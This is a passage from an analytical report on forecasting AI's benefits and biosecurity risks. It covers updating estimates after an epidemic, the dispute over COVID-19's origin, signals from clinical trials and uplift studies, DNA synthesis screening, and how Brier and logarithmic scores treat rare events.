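A single confirmed epidemic would change the forecast far more than a decade without one. An epidemic is five times as likely in a given year if the annual risk is 1.5% rather than 0.3%, and it would take about 133 years without one to offset that evidence. An epidemic would be even stronger evidence against the forecasts of the quarter of forecasters in the later survey who put the risk at 0.005% or less, because a forecast of 1% gives it at least 200 times the probability.

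A confirmed laboratory accident or attack would not by itself show that AI had contributed. If the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic is 0.2% without further AI progress and 0.48% with it, as the working estimates assume, about 58% of such epidemics would be due to AI. Even finding that someone had used a chatbot would not show whether they could have succeeded without it.

Investigators may also disagree about whether people caused the epidemic. WHO's expert group on COVID-19, which favoured an animal origin, met 52 times over more than three years without settling the question. WHO (2025) explains that China had not shared hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. One member of the group resigned and three asked for their names to be removed from the report, according to Global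 News. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the group's 27 original members write that there can be no certainty without more data.

American intelligence agencies have disagreed about the pandemic's origin. In 2023 four of them leaned towards a natural origin, while the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory origin. The CIA sided with the laboratory explanation in January 2025, but with low confidence and without new intelligence, as Fortune (2025) reports. A year later ODNI, which oversees the agencies, was less cautious. Its *Press Releases 2026* (2026) refers to "the unintentional lab leak that sparked the pandemic".

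Forecasters and scientists mostly favour an animal origin for COVID-19. In Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), more than 50 superforecasters collectively put a 74% chance on natural spread from animals. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* surveyed 168 scientists from 47 countries. Their mean probability for a natural origin was 77% and their median was 90%, according to *Most experts believe COVID-19 was probably not a lab leak*. A critic objected that the survey included very few specialists in biosafety or biosecurity.

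While such a dispute continues, a forecaster can work out the revised forecast for each origin and weight each one by the probability of that origin. For example, the next large epidemic might leave as much doubt about its origin as COVID-19 left the superforecasters, who gave a 26% chance that COVID-19 did not begin naturally. The table treats all of that 26% as human-caused and starts from equal belief in the two risk estimates.

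| Evidence | Belief that the risk is 1.5% | Average yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 0.90% |
| Ten quiet years | 47% | 0.86% |
| One confirmed human-caused epidemic | 83% | 1.30% |
| One epidemic with a 26% chance of a human cause | 59% | 1.00% |

Someone who trusted the CIA's judgement more, and put the chance of a human cause at 60%, would end with an estimate of about 1.14%. The disagreement about the cause of COVID-19 therefore affects the forecast, but less than people might expect from how bitter it is.

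The question "Will a human-caused epidemic occur by 2036?" could resolve "yes" if the CIA were the judge and "no" if WHO's experts were. A forecasting question should therefore specify who judges it and how it resolves if that judge reaches no conclusion.

### Early signals of benefit

Trial results arrive years before any change in deaths, and their effect on a forecast is easy to calculate. With the success rates in Paul's table, a product entering phase 2 has a 22% chance of approval. This rises to 64% if it succeeds in phase 2 and to 91% if it then succeeds in phase 3.

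| Signal | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| A product succeeds in phase 2 | Multiply its expected deaths averted by about three |
| It succeeds in phase 3 | Raise them by another 40% or so |
| It fails in either phase | Remove it |
| Regulators approve it | Raise them by a further 10%, and use the real launch date |
| Coverage rises by 5 points a year instead of 10 | Halve the deaths averted in the early years |
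| AI shortens recruitment or manufacture by months | Move the launch forward only if the next step also starts sooner |

In the earlier example of a vaccine about to enter phase 3, a successful trial would raise AI's expected contribution from 19,000 deaths averted a year to about 27,000.

The most important new evidence may change the baseline rather than the estimate of AI's effect. In 2025 WHO counted 18 tuberculosis vaccines in human trials, including six in phase 3. Approval of one of those six could greatly reduce the forecast of tuberculosis deaths, but they were designed long ago, so AI could be credited only with the time it saved in the last trials, approval and manufacture.

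Success rates across many products would be better evidence about AI in general. Four of the first ten AI-discovered drugs to complete phase 2 succeeded. If 14 of the next 20 did so, the combined rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 77%. That would be clearly better than the usual 34%, and it would raise the estimated chance of approval for an AI-discovered drug entering phase 1 from about 22% to 34%. It would also justify giving Amodei's prediction more than a 5% chance. But the count must include every AI-discovered drug that completes phase 2, even if its developer would prefer not to discuss the result.

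### Early signals of risk

The most useful new evidence on the risk would come from repeating the Active Site trial with newer models. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to record in advance how different results would change their estimates, a practice worth copying. The forecasters' median yearly risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7% for a fivefold uplift, so interpolating would give about 0.5% for a threefold one.

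The same approach works for the three cases behind the working estimate of 0.48%. A fivefold result would make the first case, in which AI adds little or safeguards offset it, much less likely. Suppose its chance fell from 60% to 20%, while the middle case rose to 60% and the worst to 20%. The average yearly risk would then be:

0.2 × 0.2% + 0.6 × 0.7% + 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.76%

A forecaster who would raise the estimate after bad news must also be willing to lower it after good news. Today's forecast should equal the average of the possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely each is. If there is a 20% chance that the next trial will find a fivefold uplift, the estimate after any other result should average 0.41%:

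0.2 × 0.76% + 0.8 × 0.41% = 0.48%

Forecasters who would raise their estimates for a fivefold uplift but leave them at 0.48% for anything less have not thought their forecast through. A trial as small as the first would probably detect a fivefold uplift but could easily miss a doubling, so finding no significant difference would be good evidence only against a very large effect.

New exam scores should change the forecast very little. Models have already beaten experts on the best-known tests. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review that mainly examines how far such scores are from measuring real-world risk.

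Reports of attempted misuse are harder to use, because their number depends on how hard companies look and how much they publish. If more companies begin to disclose cases, the number of reports will rise even if nobody changes their behavior. A rise in the cases that one company finds by the same method would be better evidence of a real increase. In the earlier invented breakdown, people acting alone accounted for 0.1 percentage points of a 0.3% yearly risk, so if they made twice as many serious attempts, the total risk would rise by a third, to 0.4%. One well-documented case in which AI helped somebody past a practical obstacle that had previously stopped them might justify a larger change to the forecast than dozens of suspicious conversations.

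Synthesis screening can lower the estimate, and the rules have changed since 2025. The United States now has a screening policy for federally funded research, but Congress would have to act to cover everyone else, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the deadlines for buyers had not yet arrived in November 2026. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to influence foreign suppliers, who want to sell in the American market.

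*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both customers and orders, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. A forecaster could track progress towards both targets. The second matters because a law can require screening without ensuring that it works.

In the 2025 study, screening and protected models together lowered the median yearly risk for highly capable AI from 1.25% to 0.4%. As a rough guide, then, each extra ten percentage points of confidence that both measures are fully in place lowers the risk by about 0.085 percentage points. The American policy covers only part of one measure, so on its own it should lower the estimate by less than that.

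### How scoring rules treat rare events

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true yearly risk of an epidemic is 1.5%, and one forecaster says 1.5% every year while another always says zero.

| | Always answers 0% | Always answers 1.5% |
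|---|---|---|
| Score in a quiet year | 0 | 0.000225 |
| Score in a year with an epidemic | 1 | 0.970 |
| Average score in the long run | 0.0150 | 0.0148 |

The second forecaster, who estimated the risk correctly, gets a slightly better average Brier score in the long run but a worse one in every year without an epidemic. There is a 64% chance that no epidemic will occur in 30 years, and an even chance that none will occur in about 46, so the forecaster who ignored the risk could have a perfect record for an entire career. Even in a year with an epidemic, that forecaster's score would be only slightly worse than the second forecaster's.

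The logarithmic score is much harsher. Its penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If an epidemic happens, the careful forecaster loses 4.2 points, someone who answered 0.01% loses 9.2, and someone who answered zero loses an infinite number. This discourages people from rounding small risks down to zero, but the careless forecaster still leads until an epidemic happens.

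Both rules reward people, on average, for giving their honest probability. But one rare event provides too little evidence to judge a forecaster, so more questions are needed. A set of 100 independent questions about different rare events would accumulate 190 question-years in less than two years. A forecaster who gave 0.3% to events that happen 1.5% of the time would soon be noticeable. The questions would test how well the forecaster judges small probabilities, but they would not measure the risk of an epidemic.

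Forecasters can also be tested on questions about intermediate results. Parry and colleagues ranked forecasters on 12 questions about the Active Site trial, using a score that rewards ranges for being both narrow and right. The top fifth consisted of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, though the researchers acknowledge that this cut-off was arbitrary. Doing well on one trial is limited evidence of skill at forecasting disasters, but it is better evidence than a long run of correct predictions that no disaster would happen this year.

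### A checklist for someone else's forecast

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, nobody will be able to check the forecast. A "no" to any later question is a reason to give the forecast less weight.

1. Does the forecast specify which deaths it covers, over what period, and from which source?
2. Does it define the world without the AI contribution, including the AI tools that people would still have?
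3. Does the baseline include natural epidemics and the medicines that ordinary research would produce?
4. Is there a product, a trial result, a level of coverage and a launch date without AI behind each claimed benefit?
5. Does the risk estimate draw on laboratory trials and evidence about intent, and not only on exam scores?
6. Are the benefits and the risks based on the same assumptions about AI progress?
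7. Does the forecaster give both the median and the mean, and the largest epidemic that the mean allows for?
8. Did the forecaster write down which findings would change the estimate, in which direction and by how much?
9. Does the forecaster's record include rare events that happened, or only quiet years?
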